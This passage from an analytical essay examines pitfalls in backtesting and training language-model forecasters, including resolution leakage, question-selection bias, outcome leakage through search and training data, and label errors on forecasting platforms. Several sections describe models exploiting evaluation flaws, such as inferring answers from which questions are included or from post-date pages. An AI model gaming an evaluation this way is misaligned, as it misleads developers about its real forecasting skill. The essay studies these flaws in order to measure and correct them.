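Developers of forecasting models usually run backtests rather than wait for new questions to resolve. In a backtest, a model gets information up to some past date and answers questions whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and already knows the outcome, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Inclusion can also reveal a no. In 2025, a backtest could include "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" only if the answer was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

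Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published data sets. One, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting. In another data set, of questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. These percentages do not measure how much anyone's score was inflated, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the models exploited the flaw.

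In a backtest, a model can use this trick only if it is given or guesses the date when the answers were collected. Training removes that requirement, because a model rewarded on the mixed set of one-year and ten-year questions learns from the labels to answer yes when the deadline is distant.

Paleka and colleagues and Lehmann both propose keeping a question only if every possible answer to it could have been verified by now. The rule depends on the question's deadline, whether or not the question has already resolved. Applied to the mixed set after two years, it keeps all 1,000 short questions and discards all 1,000 long ones, including the 98 that have correct labels. Discarding those 98 labels is worthwhile because they are what would teach the model to predict 100%.

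The rule leaves long-horizon questions unlabeled until their full period has passed. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. In 2019 a sequence of earthquakes reaching magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the forecast probability of a large one was below 10%. Lehmann sees no alternative to waiting until 2038 to judge the forecast, unless one is willing to assume how the risk spreads over the years. Waiting is even less practical for language models. A clean backtest needs questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, and Paleka and colleagues show that the usable period is getting shorter as developers release models sooner after that date. The remaining questions have short horizons, and success on them may not carry over to long-horizon ones. Training on events in date order does not fix this, and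 the topics that question writers prefer remain overrepresented. The rule thus replaces a wrong label rate for long-horizon claims with no labels at all, which is the failure of positivity described earlier. This is safer, because a developer can at least see that the labels are missing.

### Questions written from the news

Even if a question passes this test, the fact that it was asked can hint at the answer. To get more questions than forecasting platforms supply, some researchers have a language model read news articles and write questions that the articles answer. All the deadlines have passed and all the labels have arrived, but an article usually exists because something happened. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open.

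Paleka and colleagues tested how much this reveals on a data set that Hui Dai and colleagues had built from daily news. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 that predates the events, to answer the questions from their wording alone. It was right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which were balanced so that a constant answer would be right half the time. On questions with four options (25% by guessing), it was right up to 80% of the time, and still 55% after Paleka and colleagues regenerated the questions with a newer model and better instructions. On questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, it was right 55% and 59% of the time, respectively.

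Balancing the answers evidently did not remove the clues. One question asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have answered almost certainly not. The answer was yes, because the question came from a report of the discovery. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the data set consists of questions this specific, though they call the estimate subjective. Adding altered versions that resolve the other way only partly fixes the problem, and the questions remain just as oddly specific.

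Reporters also stop covering subjects that have ended. Suppose a company shut down in early 2025. In 2024, it would have been reasonable to ask a forecaster about the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But a question writer working from the news would be unlikely to include that question, because by that quarter hardly anyone was writing about the company.

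Waiting longer would not help here, because the selection happens when someone writes the question. Questions that would have resolved no are missing altogether. Adding detail to a claim can never make it more probable. For example, a body in a trash can on a particular Detroit block is less likely than a body in a trash can somewhere in Detroit. But in questions written from the news, detail is a sign that the event happened, so a model trained on them could well learn to wrongly rank the narrower claim above the broader one.

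### Outcomes that leak through the text

Even with better questions, a model can find the outcome in something it has read, and recent work has concentrated on measuring this second kind of leak. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written reasoning into single statements, estimated how much each one moved the forecast, and checked whether it was public knowledge before the backtest date. They gave three language models a search tool limited to earlier pages and asked them 827 questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. Between 16.7% and 18.5% of the reasoning, weighted by its influence on the forecast, still rested on later information, which came from pages with wrong dates or later edits. When a second process checked every statement and discarded those that used later information, this share fell to between 2.7%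 and 4.2%. On a separate set of older questions, the same checking lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

The other route is through the training data, which may already contain the outcome. The usual check for memorisation is whether a model scores better on events from before the end of its training data than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the end of their training data. Four failed, although they could not have memorised any of the answers. Models legitimately have more information about the period close to the end of their data, which produces the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this effect from memorisation, however many questions there are.

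They therefore use outside information, either the exact date on which the training data end, where memorisation should produce a sudden jump in the score, or a comparison model known to be clean. To test these methods, they trained two copies of one model on the same documents but removed the outcomes for one copy. The copy that saw the outcomes had no advantage on questions with no planted documents, but its advantage grew steadily with the number of documents, reaching 0.063 in Brier score at 64 per question. Among commercial models, they found one clear jump, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models with suspicious scores showed no significant leakage after adjustment, but for those models the method could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.1 or more.

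## Which questions do forecasting platforms ask, resolve and void?

A question written from the news can contain a hint of its answer because its author already knows the outcome. People write questions on forecasting platforms before anyone knows the outcome, which removes this hint. But several groups of people can still keep a claim from getting a label.

### From proposal to label

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, and staff write many themselves. According to Metaculus, moderators choose the best proposals, help edit them, and approve only as many as forecasters can give proper attention. They prioritize science, technology, artificial intelligence, health, geopolitics and effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good), so a clear, checkable question about something else may never open. Forecasters enter probabilities on open questions without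 staking money.

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. They follow its written criteria as closely as they can, and if the data source it names has disappeared, they look for an equivalent. For questions that might rank among the top 1% in impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more named people who decide the outcome. This makes the most important questions less likely to end without an answer. Metaculus voids other questions for reasons their authors could hardly have foreseen. One question asked whether, before 2026, Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous because Facebook had already introduced one before the question opened, which the author didn't know.

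Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders commonly read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62%. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes how a Polymarket contract gets its label. Anyone may propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours. A disputed outcome can go to a vote.

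*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 3.29 million Polymarket markets up to 1 September 2026. It found a final resolution for 94% but trades for only 74%. The missing 26% is an upper limit on the untraded share, because some old records are lost and the catalogue includes technical entries. Polymarket reports zero trading for 89,021 of the resolved markets, about 3% of the total. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 210,608 Kalshi contracts up to the end of 2025. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical annulment rate of about 8% for Metaculus.

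| | Metaculus | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | no published rate | no published rate | no published rate |
| Listed but never traded | no trading | 3% to 26% | no published rate |
| Voided | about 8% | no published rate | at most 1.4% |
| Disputed | no published rate | 0.2% of proposed outcomes | no published rate |
| Resolved yes | about 30% | 40% (sports, crypto and politics) | 38% |

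The 1.4% for Kalshi is the share of contracts past their closing date that had not resolved to yes or no, though some of these may just have been late. It excludes claims that no one proposed, which can't be counted.

### Selection by the people who ask

Rejection rates are unknown for human moderators, but Bosse and colleagues counted the rejections in an automated system. They had language models with web access write 14,073 questions based on 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other models then rated each question for quality, clarity and whether a machine could resolve it. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three, then removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, or 11%. A human expert later checked 100 of these and found that three should be annulled. From this, the researchers estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, half that of Metaculus.

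They take the low voiding rate as a sign of quality, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but almost nine in ten candidates had been removed before anyone made a forecast. Some were duplicates or poor questions, and others were presumably claims that were worth making but hard to check. Strict rules at the start reduce later voiding, so a developer who looks only at the voiding rate will miss most of the selection.

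Platforms also differ in what they ask about. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, combines questions from several platforms with questions generated from public data. Paleka and colleagues reproduce its breakdown by topic, shown here with the public data sources combined:

| Topic | Manifold | Metaculus | Polymarket | Public data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 9 | 109 | 12 | 3,220 | 3,353 |
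| Economics and business | 13 | 55 | 154 | 675 | 899 |
| Sports | 65 | 18 | 468 | 137 | 688 |
| Politics and governance | 16 | 128 | 188 | 0 | 335 |
| Healthcare and biology | 8 | 71 | 3 | 215 | 297 |
| Science and technology | 66 | 172 | 15 | 1 | 259 |
| Arts and recreation | 42 | 10 | 65 | 0 | 117 |
| Environment and energy | 2 | 37 | 7 | 52 | 98 |
| Other | 151 | 122 | 2 | 75 | 356 |
| All | 372 | 722 | 914 | 4,375 | 6,402 |

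(The totals include 19 questions from a fourth platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative.)

Sports account for half of the Polymarket questions but only 2% of those from Metaculus, where science and technology is the largest group. Many Manifold questions are personal, such as whether the author will go to the gym today. More than half of the whole benchmark is about security and defence, but nearly all of those questions come from one database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates about whether violence in some region will increase. A model trained on this mix would therefore have thousands of labels about conflict, but they would cover very few kinds of question.

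The combined monthly trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, Pew Research Center). In Le's earlier Kalshi data, sports made up two-thirds of all trades and about three-quarters of the contracts traded. Cryptocurrency prices had the most separate markets, 76,181, compared with 6,609 for politics. Jia and colleagues count 357,359 Polymarket markets on sports, 243,242 on crypto and 20,330 on science.

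Fewer figures are available on how long questions take to resolve. Metaculus ran a tournament for forecasting bots between January and April 2026 in which every question resolved by the end of May. Bosse and colleagues told their system to write questions that would resolve within about three months. Metaculus also asks about events decades away, but those questions have produced few labels so far. Around 2023, its track record had only eight questions with forecasts made five years before they resolved.

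An uneven mix of topics and horizons mainly makes a model less accurate on the kinds of claim that are rare or absent. Common kinds can be affected too if the decision to ask depends on information the model lacks. For example, people tend to ask whether a particular bank will fail this month when they have heard that it is in trouble. If the model's inputs don't include what they heard, then among banks with the same inputs, those that someone asked about will fail more often than the others. A model trained on these questions would overestimate the risk for banks that nobody asked about.

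### Why most questions resolve no

Most platform questions resolve no. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. On the site's main feed, the figure is about 30%. Metaculus reported only 20% for its tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The rate has varied even more in the past. In *Which percentage of Metaculus questions resolving in Q1 2019 will resolve positively?*, Metaculus user hzds (2018) asked forecasters to predict the rate for that quarter. They expected 26%, but it was 17.5%. Over about four months of the COVID-19 pandemic, it was around 54%, according to a rough count by Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, quoted by Dubrawski.

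One reason so many questions resolve no is that they often ask whether something new will happen by a deadline. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. Another reason is that platforms sometimes split one question into several contracts, only one of which can resolve yes. Polymarket had a separate contract for each candidate in the 2024 American presidential election, and of the five that Jia and colleagues list, one resolved yes and four resolved no. Such splitting may also explain why only 24% of Kalshi's weather contracts resolve yes, if many of them cover temperature ranges of which only one can be right.

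The yes-rate is therefore partly a fact about how people write questions. If Metaculus reworded every question as its opposite, 30% would become 70% without any change in the world. A model trained on these questions may learn to lean towards no, which will help it on more questions of the same kind. For claims that come from elsewhere, such as a user's remark that a treaty will stay in force, the same habit could make it less accurate. (A data set collected before all the deadlines have passed will also have the surplus of early yes resolutions described above.)

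### Why money avoids distant questions

Traders have little direct influence on which markets get labels, since Polymarket resolves even those that nobody trades. Their choices matter if a developer discards thinly traded markets, as Le does below ten trades, or uses the market price as a probability estimate. Prices are least reliable for distant events, and a main reason is that money in an open position usually earns nothing elsewhere.

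*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains the problem using a model that the economist Werner Antweiler published in 2012. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening. The trader expects to gain 10 cents by holding the contract, whether it resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 50 cents in a savings account at 4% interest would earn 11 cents with no risk, so the trader has no reason to buy the five-year contract.

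The effect also pushes prices towards 50%. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event two years away happens, and traders know the event has a 20% chance and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. They will buy the contract only below 18.5 cents, where the expected 20 cents beats the interest. Betting against the event means putting up about 80 cents and giving up much more interest, so they will do that only if the contract's price is above 26 cents. Between 18.5 and 26 cents, none of them has a reason to trade, and that gap extends much further above 20 than below it. For an event with an 80% chance, the gap runs from 74 to 81.5 cents. If the event is only four days away, the gap shrinks to a small fraction of a cent.

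In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found such a bias in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before a market expired, but prices for distant events were too close to 50%. Maresca puts the error at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Le also finds that prices on Kalshi are more compressed toward 50% at long horizons, particularly in politics, where a price of 70 cents a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Neither result shows how much of the error comes from locked-up money. Traders usually also have less information about distant events, and Maresca warns that the two effects are easy to confuse.

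To separate them, Maresca simulated markets in which language models did the trading. The models had equally good information whether the event was four days or two years away, and some of the markets paid interest on open positions. Moving from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points of bias, whereas an extension of Antweiler's model predicted about 6. Participation fell much more, from 75% of traders' wealth in the short markets to 17% in the long ones. Paying interest raised the share in long markets to 62% and removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy.

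A simulation like this lets the researcher change only the horizon or the interest, and compare prices with the true probability, which nobody knows in a real market. In Maresca's markets, most of the money could leave without making the price much less accurate. The bias among human traders could be larger than the 0.72 points in the simulation. Maresca cites earlier work in which language models traded more like textbook investors than people do, with smaller bubbles. Models also don't need the money for living expenses, even when told to have a medium tolerance for risk. The simulation is better evidence that waiting drives traders away and interest brings them back than it is of the size of the error in a real market.

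For months, Polymarket traders could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. The price implied a 4% chance of the Second Coming if read as a probability. But a buyer would earn 4.2% by waiting for the market to settle, so the price also makes sense if traders were practically certain and wanted to be paid for waiting. Gebele and Matthes estimated how much traders discount a delayed dollar, using similar markets where one side had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and never had a large reversal. Adjusting for this discount removed 48% to 88% of the link between a longer wait and a lower price in nearly certain markets. Those prices probably still reflected some real doubt, which their method would count as part of the discount, making the effect of waiting look somewhat larger than it is.

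Both exchanges now pay interest on open positions to compensate traders for waiting. Kalshi started in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025, paying 4% a year on selected long-dated positions. The interest is based on a position's current value rather than the amount originally invested, so someone who puts $500 into contracts that then lose half their price earns interest on $250. Too few long markets have resolved since these changes to measure the effect on accuracy directly.

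Polymarket also lets traders release some of the locked-up money early. If exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, must win, a trader who has bet against both A and B will receive $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise. Polymarket lets the trader exchange the two bets for $1 now and a contract on C. Gebele and Matthes find smaller discounts in markets with this feature.

Some distant questions attract a lot of money anyway. According to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), people had traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 American elections by 4 November 2026, more than the $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms. Traders can sell these contracts before 2028 because a famous contest produces regular news and attracts other buyers. A contract on a drug's effects over ten years would probably have little news and few buyers. The $3.1 billion is still only about 6% of what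 people traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in July 2026 alone. Traders' interest may make a distant contract's price more accurate, but it doesn't make the question resolve sooner.

### Selection by the people who resolve

People who resolve questions act after the event, so their decisions can depend directly on the outcome. Voiding few questions limits how much they can change the overall yes-rate. If 8% of Metaculus questions are voided and 30% of the rest resolve yes, the yes-rate for all questions must lie between 28%, if every voided question should have resolved no, and 36%, if every one should have resolved yes. This assumes that every voided question has an answer. The range is wider for subjects where more questions go without an answer. On Kalshi, 5.9% of political contracts past their closing date had no yes or no result, compared with 0.5% of weather contracts.

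The direction of the bias depends on why questions are voided. Questions that can realistically end only in yes or annulment leave too many yes labels. Voiding can also remove surprises. Metaculus annuls questions when events overturn an assumption behind them, for example that an organisation will publish a certain figure. In the sample that Bosse and colleagues had checked by hand, all three questions that needed annulling depended on data that did not exist, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. If such questions disappear, a model gets fewer labels from unusual times and may overestimate how often events go as question writers expected.

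Resolvers can also make the opposite mistake of answering a question they should have voided. This is tempting when a no requires evidence that something did not happen. A lack of reports is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, because an attack would be widely reported, but it is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury has not added five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list. Bosse and colleagues' resolvers, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got the sanctions question wrong. On their own, the three agents would have voided none of the 1,499 questions. A second model, which the researchers used to settle disagreements, voided five. In the sample of 100, the complete system failed to void two of the three questions that should have been voided, and gave one wrong yes and one wrong no. These numbers are too small to show a bias towards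 yes or no, but if resolvers treat a lack of reports as a no, a model trained on their answers will learn probabilities that are too low for obscure events.

Disputes could catch such mistakes, but they are rare. Jia and colleagues count 4,334 disputes on Polymarket against 2.12 million proposed outcomes, or about one in 490. The error rate may differ, because an error leads to a dispute only if somebody notices it within two hours and cares enough to object, and in a thinly traded market there may be nobody with money at stake. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly had mistaken or controversial resolutions, and they show that wrong labels weaken a proper score's guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score. If 2% of labels are flipped at random, a forecaster who knows for certain that an event will happen gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting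 98%.

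## What do language models learn from resolved questions, and does it carry over?

Developers who train forecasting models add their own filters to the platforms' filters. They need many questions that resolved after a model's existing training data end. Platforms supply too few, so several groups now generate questions automatically and keep the ones they can easily resolve. Models trained this way become better forecasters, but how far the improvement extends to other questions depends partly on which ones the developers discarded.

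### What two pipelines discard

For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues wrote questions as of dates between July 2024 and January 2025, with horizons from days to several weeks, and labeled them using later news. They dropped the questions that their resolving model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not settle with high confidence, which left 5,120 for training. They do not report how many they dropped, so readers cannot put limits on the resulting bias the way they can for Metaculus, which annuls 8% of its questions.

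Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, publish the counts for OpenForesight, a data set they built from 248,321 news articles. One language model wrote three questions per article, each with a short answer taken from the text, and a second model vetted them.

| Stage | Questions left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 744,963 | |
| Passed the validity check | 295,274 | 449,689 |
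| Best question from each article | 157,260 | 138,014 |
| Answer not given away by the question | 150,500 | 6,760 |
| Answer is not a number | 62,279 | 88,221 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 10,096 |

The validity check removed 60% of the questions, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Many of those questions may have had a clear answer in another article, but their labels are missing because nobody paid to check more than one article per question. The whole training set cost $2,200, or about four cents per question kept.

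Removing questions with numerical answers cut the remaining set by 59%. Among the questions left, the most common answers were people's names (about 45%) and places (20%). A model trained on them gets hardly any practice in estimating quantities.

OpenForesight's questions also have the weakness of all questions written from the news, which is that a question gets written only if an article reports its answer. Chandak and colleagues' example, generated from a later article, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. If parliament had postponed the vote, no article would have reported a name, and the question would not exist. A model trained on such questions therefore learns which names are likely given that a confirmation takes place, as in de Finetti's called-off bet, but not how often such votes are postponed. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by writing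 the question before the outcome is known, but they then have to find the outcome afterwards.

### Filters on punctuality and price

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on live questions. Every evening the system selects 500 questions due to resolve the next day, and the model searches the web and gives a probability for each. The following evening the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model. Over five days, it could not retrieve outcomes in time for an average of 35.65% of the questions, and it discarded them. Some sources had not yet published the result, and some events had been postponed or cancelled.

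A loss this large could introduce a lot of bias. If 30% of the questions with outcomes resolved yes, the yes rate for all the questions could be anywhere from 19% to 55%. The same calculation for Metaculus gives 28% to 36%. The direction of the bias depends on how the system treats delays. When a parliament postpones a vote, "Will the bill pass tomorrow?" should resolve no, but a system that labels it "no outcome yet" leaves that no out of the data. Waiting longer would recover some of the missing labels. For their separate daily benchmark, Han and colleagues look up the answers two days after asking, because more are available by then.

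*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) takes its 2,113 training questions from Polymarket. Each had at least $5,000 of trading, a horizon of 7 to 90 days and a market price between 10 and 90 cents at the time of the forecast. The price rule removes questions that traders considered practically settled, which leaves a harder and more informative set. But the model does not see the price during training. If two events look equally far-fetched to the model, and traders know something that makes one of them plausible, only that one stays in the data. The model therefore learns to overestimate how often far-fetched events happen. Doctors' choice of whom to catheterize had the same effect on the networks that read ECGs.

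### How accurate the automatic labels are

Large data sets are practical because language models resolve the questions. Bosse and colleagues found four errors in a hand-checked sample of 100, and from these they estimate that their automatic resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Careful checking took their expert 13 minutes per question. At that speed, checking all of OpenForesight would take more than 11,000 hours.

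Two of those four errors were reversed answers. If 2% of labels are reversed at random, a model will learn to give about 3% to events with a true probability of 1%, but its estimate for events with a true probability of 40% will hardly change. For most questions, reversed labels matter less than selection bias, but they make the labels unreliable for rare events.

Chandak and colleagues checked their labels by giving another model each question with its source article, and it reached the recorded answer 95% of the time. This check can't detect whether an article reported its event late, in which case earlier articles, including those the forecasting model gets to read, may already contain the answer. For their test questions, they had a model with a search tool find the true date of each event, and they dropped questions whose events had happened too early. They skipped this step for the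 training questions because of its cost, so some of those questions probably reward a model for finding an answer that was already in print.

### What the models gained

All four training projects used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at the same question and training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that scored higher. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

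The starting score was very poor, since always answering 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. If about 30% of these questions resolved yes, as on Metaculus' main feed, always answering 30% would get 0.21. So a little over half of the improvement could have come from learning that most questions resolve no, and that part would not carry over to claims with a different yes-rate. The rest requires telling likely events from unlikely ones.

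Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight and 2,000 Metaculus questions, with a reward that combined accuracy and a Brier score adapted to free-form answers. They tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets they didn't use in training. The trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, and gave more correct answers than the largest Qwen3 model. The three small models that Han and colleagues trained also improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration over eight days.

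In *Do Your Own Research*, training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 held-out questions, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, which shows how hard the questions are after the price filter removes the easy ones. The market price scored 0.189 on the same questions, so better forecasts were evidently possible, but neither model showed much skill without seeing the price.

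### From one kind of question to another

The best evidence that something general carries over comes from tests that don't involve forecasting. After training on OpenForesight, the model was better calibrated on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). News editors had no part in choosing these questions, so the improvement can't be an adaptation to their tastes.

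This result could have two explanations, however. The model may have learned to recognize when it is likely to be wrong, which would help almost anywhere. Or it may have learned to state lower probabilities throughout, which helps where it began overconfident and hurts elsewhere. Calibration error alone cannot distinguish between the two. All three tests also have answer keys, so they only provide evidence about transfer from one set of checkable questions to another.

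The benefit did not even extend to every type of forecasting question. In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 free-form questions, on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, or on 10,000 of each. Free-form training raised accuracy on free-form questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Yes-or-no training improved performance on the Metaculus questions but did very little for free-form ones. Only the mixture helped with both, so the final model's training included Metaculus questions.

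The format may be part of the reason, since a free-form answer comes with a probability that the model's guess is right and a yes-or-no answer does not. But the free-form questions from the news are also based on events that happened, while the Metaculus questions are about whether an event will happen. So a model could become good at naming the next prime minister without learning how often governments miss their own deadlines.

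Accuracy also varies by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) kept 392 of about 10,000 questions from forecasting platforms, discarding many because they were personal, thinly traded or did not test forecasting. They tested several models from 2025, without extra training or news, on 25 questions from each of six subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sport. These figures are uncertain with so few questions, and a subject is easier if nearly all its questions resolve the same way. Still, a good average score is weak evidence of accuracy on a subject that the test set barely covers.

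### From short horizons to long ones

If a model trained on questions that resolve within weeks also became better at forecasting over years, the shortage of long-horizon labels would matter less. None of the published pipelines tests this directly. Turtel and colleagues mixed horizons of days and weeks in training and did not break down the results by horizon. Han and colleagues trained and tested on events due the next day.

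In Chandak and colleagues' monthly results, accuracy declined gradually from May to August 2025 for both the trained and untrained models, though the trained version was better in every month. The decline more likely came from what the models had learned in training going out of date than from having to predict further ahead, because for each question the models could read articles published until a month before it resolved.

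The same researchers also tested the model on questions with deadlines as late as 2028. Since these questions have no outcomes yet, the researchers measured whether the model's answers were consistent, for instance whether its probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 100%. They ran ten such checks and measured violations in two ways, by the profit a trader could make from the contradictions and by a statistical test. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19%, but the detailed results give 15% and 4%, and averaging the ten checks confirms the lower figures.

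After training, the model's probabilities for claims and their denials became less consistent, by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other. A model that leans towards no, however a question is worded, would produce this inconsistency, but the results don't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Even if the forecasts were consistent, they could all be wrong.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, do separate short horizons from long ones. Their models use tools to look up prices and news for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and then predict its stock's return over 1 to 126 trading days. A prediction scores 0 if its direction is wrong and otherwise up to 100, depending on how close it is to the actual return. If a stock gains 5%, for example, a prediction of 3% scores 75 and one of 0.5% scores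 18. The models first learned from worked demonstrations and then from rewards based on actual returns.

| | 1 to 10 trading days | 21 to 126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained 30B model | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained 8B model matched GLM-5.3, a leading general-purpose model, on short horizons but trailed it by 14 points on long ones. The trained model had plenty of long-horizon labels, which made up 48% of its training tasks, so the gap does not show that skill learned on short horizons fails to carry over to long ones.

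These results also don't show whether training narrowed or widened the gap between horizons. The 8B model scored 24.0 before training and 47.0 afterwards, but Guo and colleagues don't break down the untrained model's score by horizon. If the untrained model was equally good at both horizons, training opened a gap of 5.6 points, but if it was 10 points worse on long horizons, training nearly halved the gap.

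Before training, the model's typical prediction was only about a seventh the size of the actual move. Multiplying all its predictions by the best single number would have raised its score to 31.6, and using a different number for each horizon would have raised it to 34.2. This suggests that the untrained model was poor at estimating how far prices move over different periods. Labels at every horizon could correct that, but labels for one-day moves alone could not.

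GLM-5.3's advantage on long horizons may not reflect forecasting skill either. It came out in August 2026, after the last prediction date, whereas the trained models started from versions released before the first. GLM-5.3 scored 69.8 in the earliest test period, 52.7 in the next and 34.2 in the latest, while a simple rule that assumes recent trends will continue stayed between 41 and 43. Training on later news would produce such a decline. It would also probably help more in predicting whether a share rose over half a year than how it moved on a particular day. Zhang and Stadie proved that falling scores alone cannot establish that a model has memorized the outcomes, but this is hardly a fair comparison of forecasting skill across horizons.

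On live questions, language models may be weakest shortly before resolution. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,367 events from prediction markets and found that, as resolution approaches, they absorb new information more slowly than the markets do. The comparison includes only events that had resolved by 11 October 2025, so it can't show how well models or markets forecast years ahead.

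### Selection when every label exists

The stock study is also an unusually clean example of selection, because every share has a recorded price and no labels need to be missing. Guo and colleagues created the selection by having an AI reviewer judge each candidate task from the evidence available at the time, then keeping the tasks where its judgement matched the price's later direction. They filtered both the training and test tasks this way, so the evidence in them tends to point in the right direction.

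The researchers also report scores on all 412 candidates from the last test period, of which 130 had passed the screen. The trained 8B model scored 46.5 on the selected tasks but 25.9 on all of them, below the trend-following rule's 28.3. The 30B model fell from 54.2 to 35.2 but stayed in first place. These averages imply scores on the 282 rejected tasks of about 16 for the 8B model, 22 for the trend-following rule and 26 for the 30B model. The 8B model therefore beat the trend-following rule only on tasks where the researchers had checked in advance that the evidence was a good guide.

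In the paper's own tests, the 8B model scored 40.7 with the screening and 34.4 without it after the first stage of training. But the test tasks had passed the same kind of screen, so this comparison could not measure what the model had lost on tasks that the screen would exclude.

Every system scored lower on the full set, which may be partly because its tasks are harder, so the change in ranking is more informative than the size of the drop. A developer who used the selected tasks to choose between the 8B model and the trend-following rule would have made the wrong choice for the stock market as a whole.

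### Does the order of training matter?

Another possible reason for weak long-range skill is the order of the training questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model changes as it learns from outcomes. If the questions come in random order, it may learn who won an election and then have to predict the winners of the earlier primaries. It can then be rewarded for remembering the later event rather than for forecasting.

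Sorting the questions by date removes this problem, but by the time the model reaches a question about November, it has already learned what happened up to October. Even if the question's text and articles come from a year earlier, the model is forecasting only a few weeks ahead, and it is never trained to forecast with a year of events missing. Paleka and colleagues conclude that sorting only teaches a model to predict over shorter horizons. They would prefer a method that penalizes memorizing events, but they do not offer one.

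Chandak and colleagues tried both orders and found no notable difference on their validation set, 207 questions from July 2025, which came after all the training questions. With either order, the model had seen the same events before validation, and the set contained no distant questions. The result is good evidence that order matters little for forecasting soon after training ends, but it does not test Paleka and colleagues' warning about long horizons.

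Repeated passes through the data may also have weakened the comparison. The final OpenForesight model went through its training questions five times. If the experiment on order did the same, even the sorted version had already been trained on every later event when it began its second pass. A fairer test would use a single pass and then ask about events at several distances in time from the last training event.

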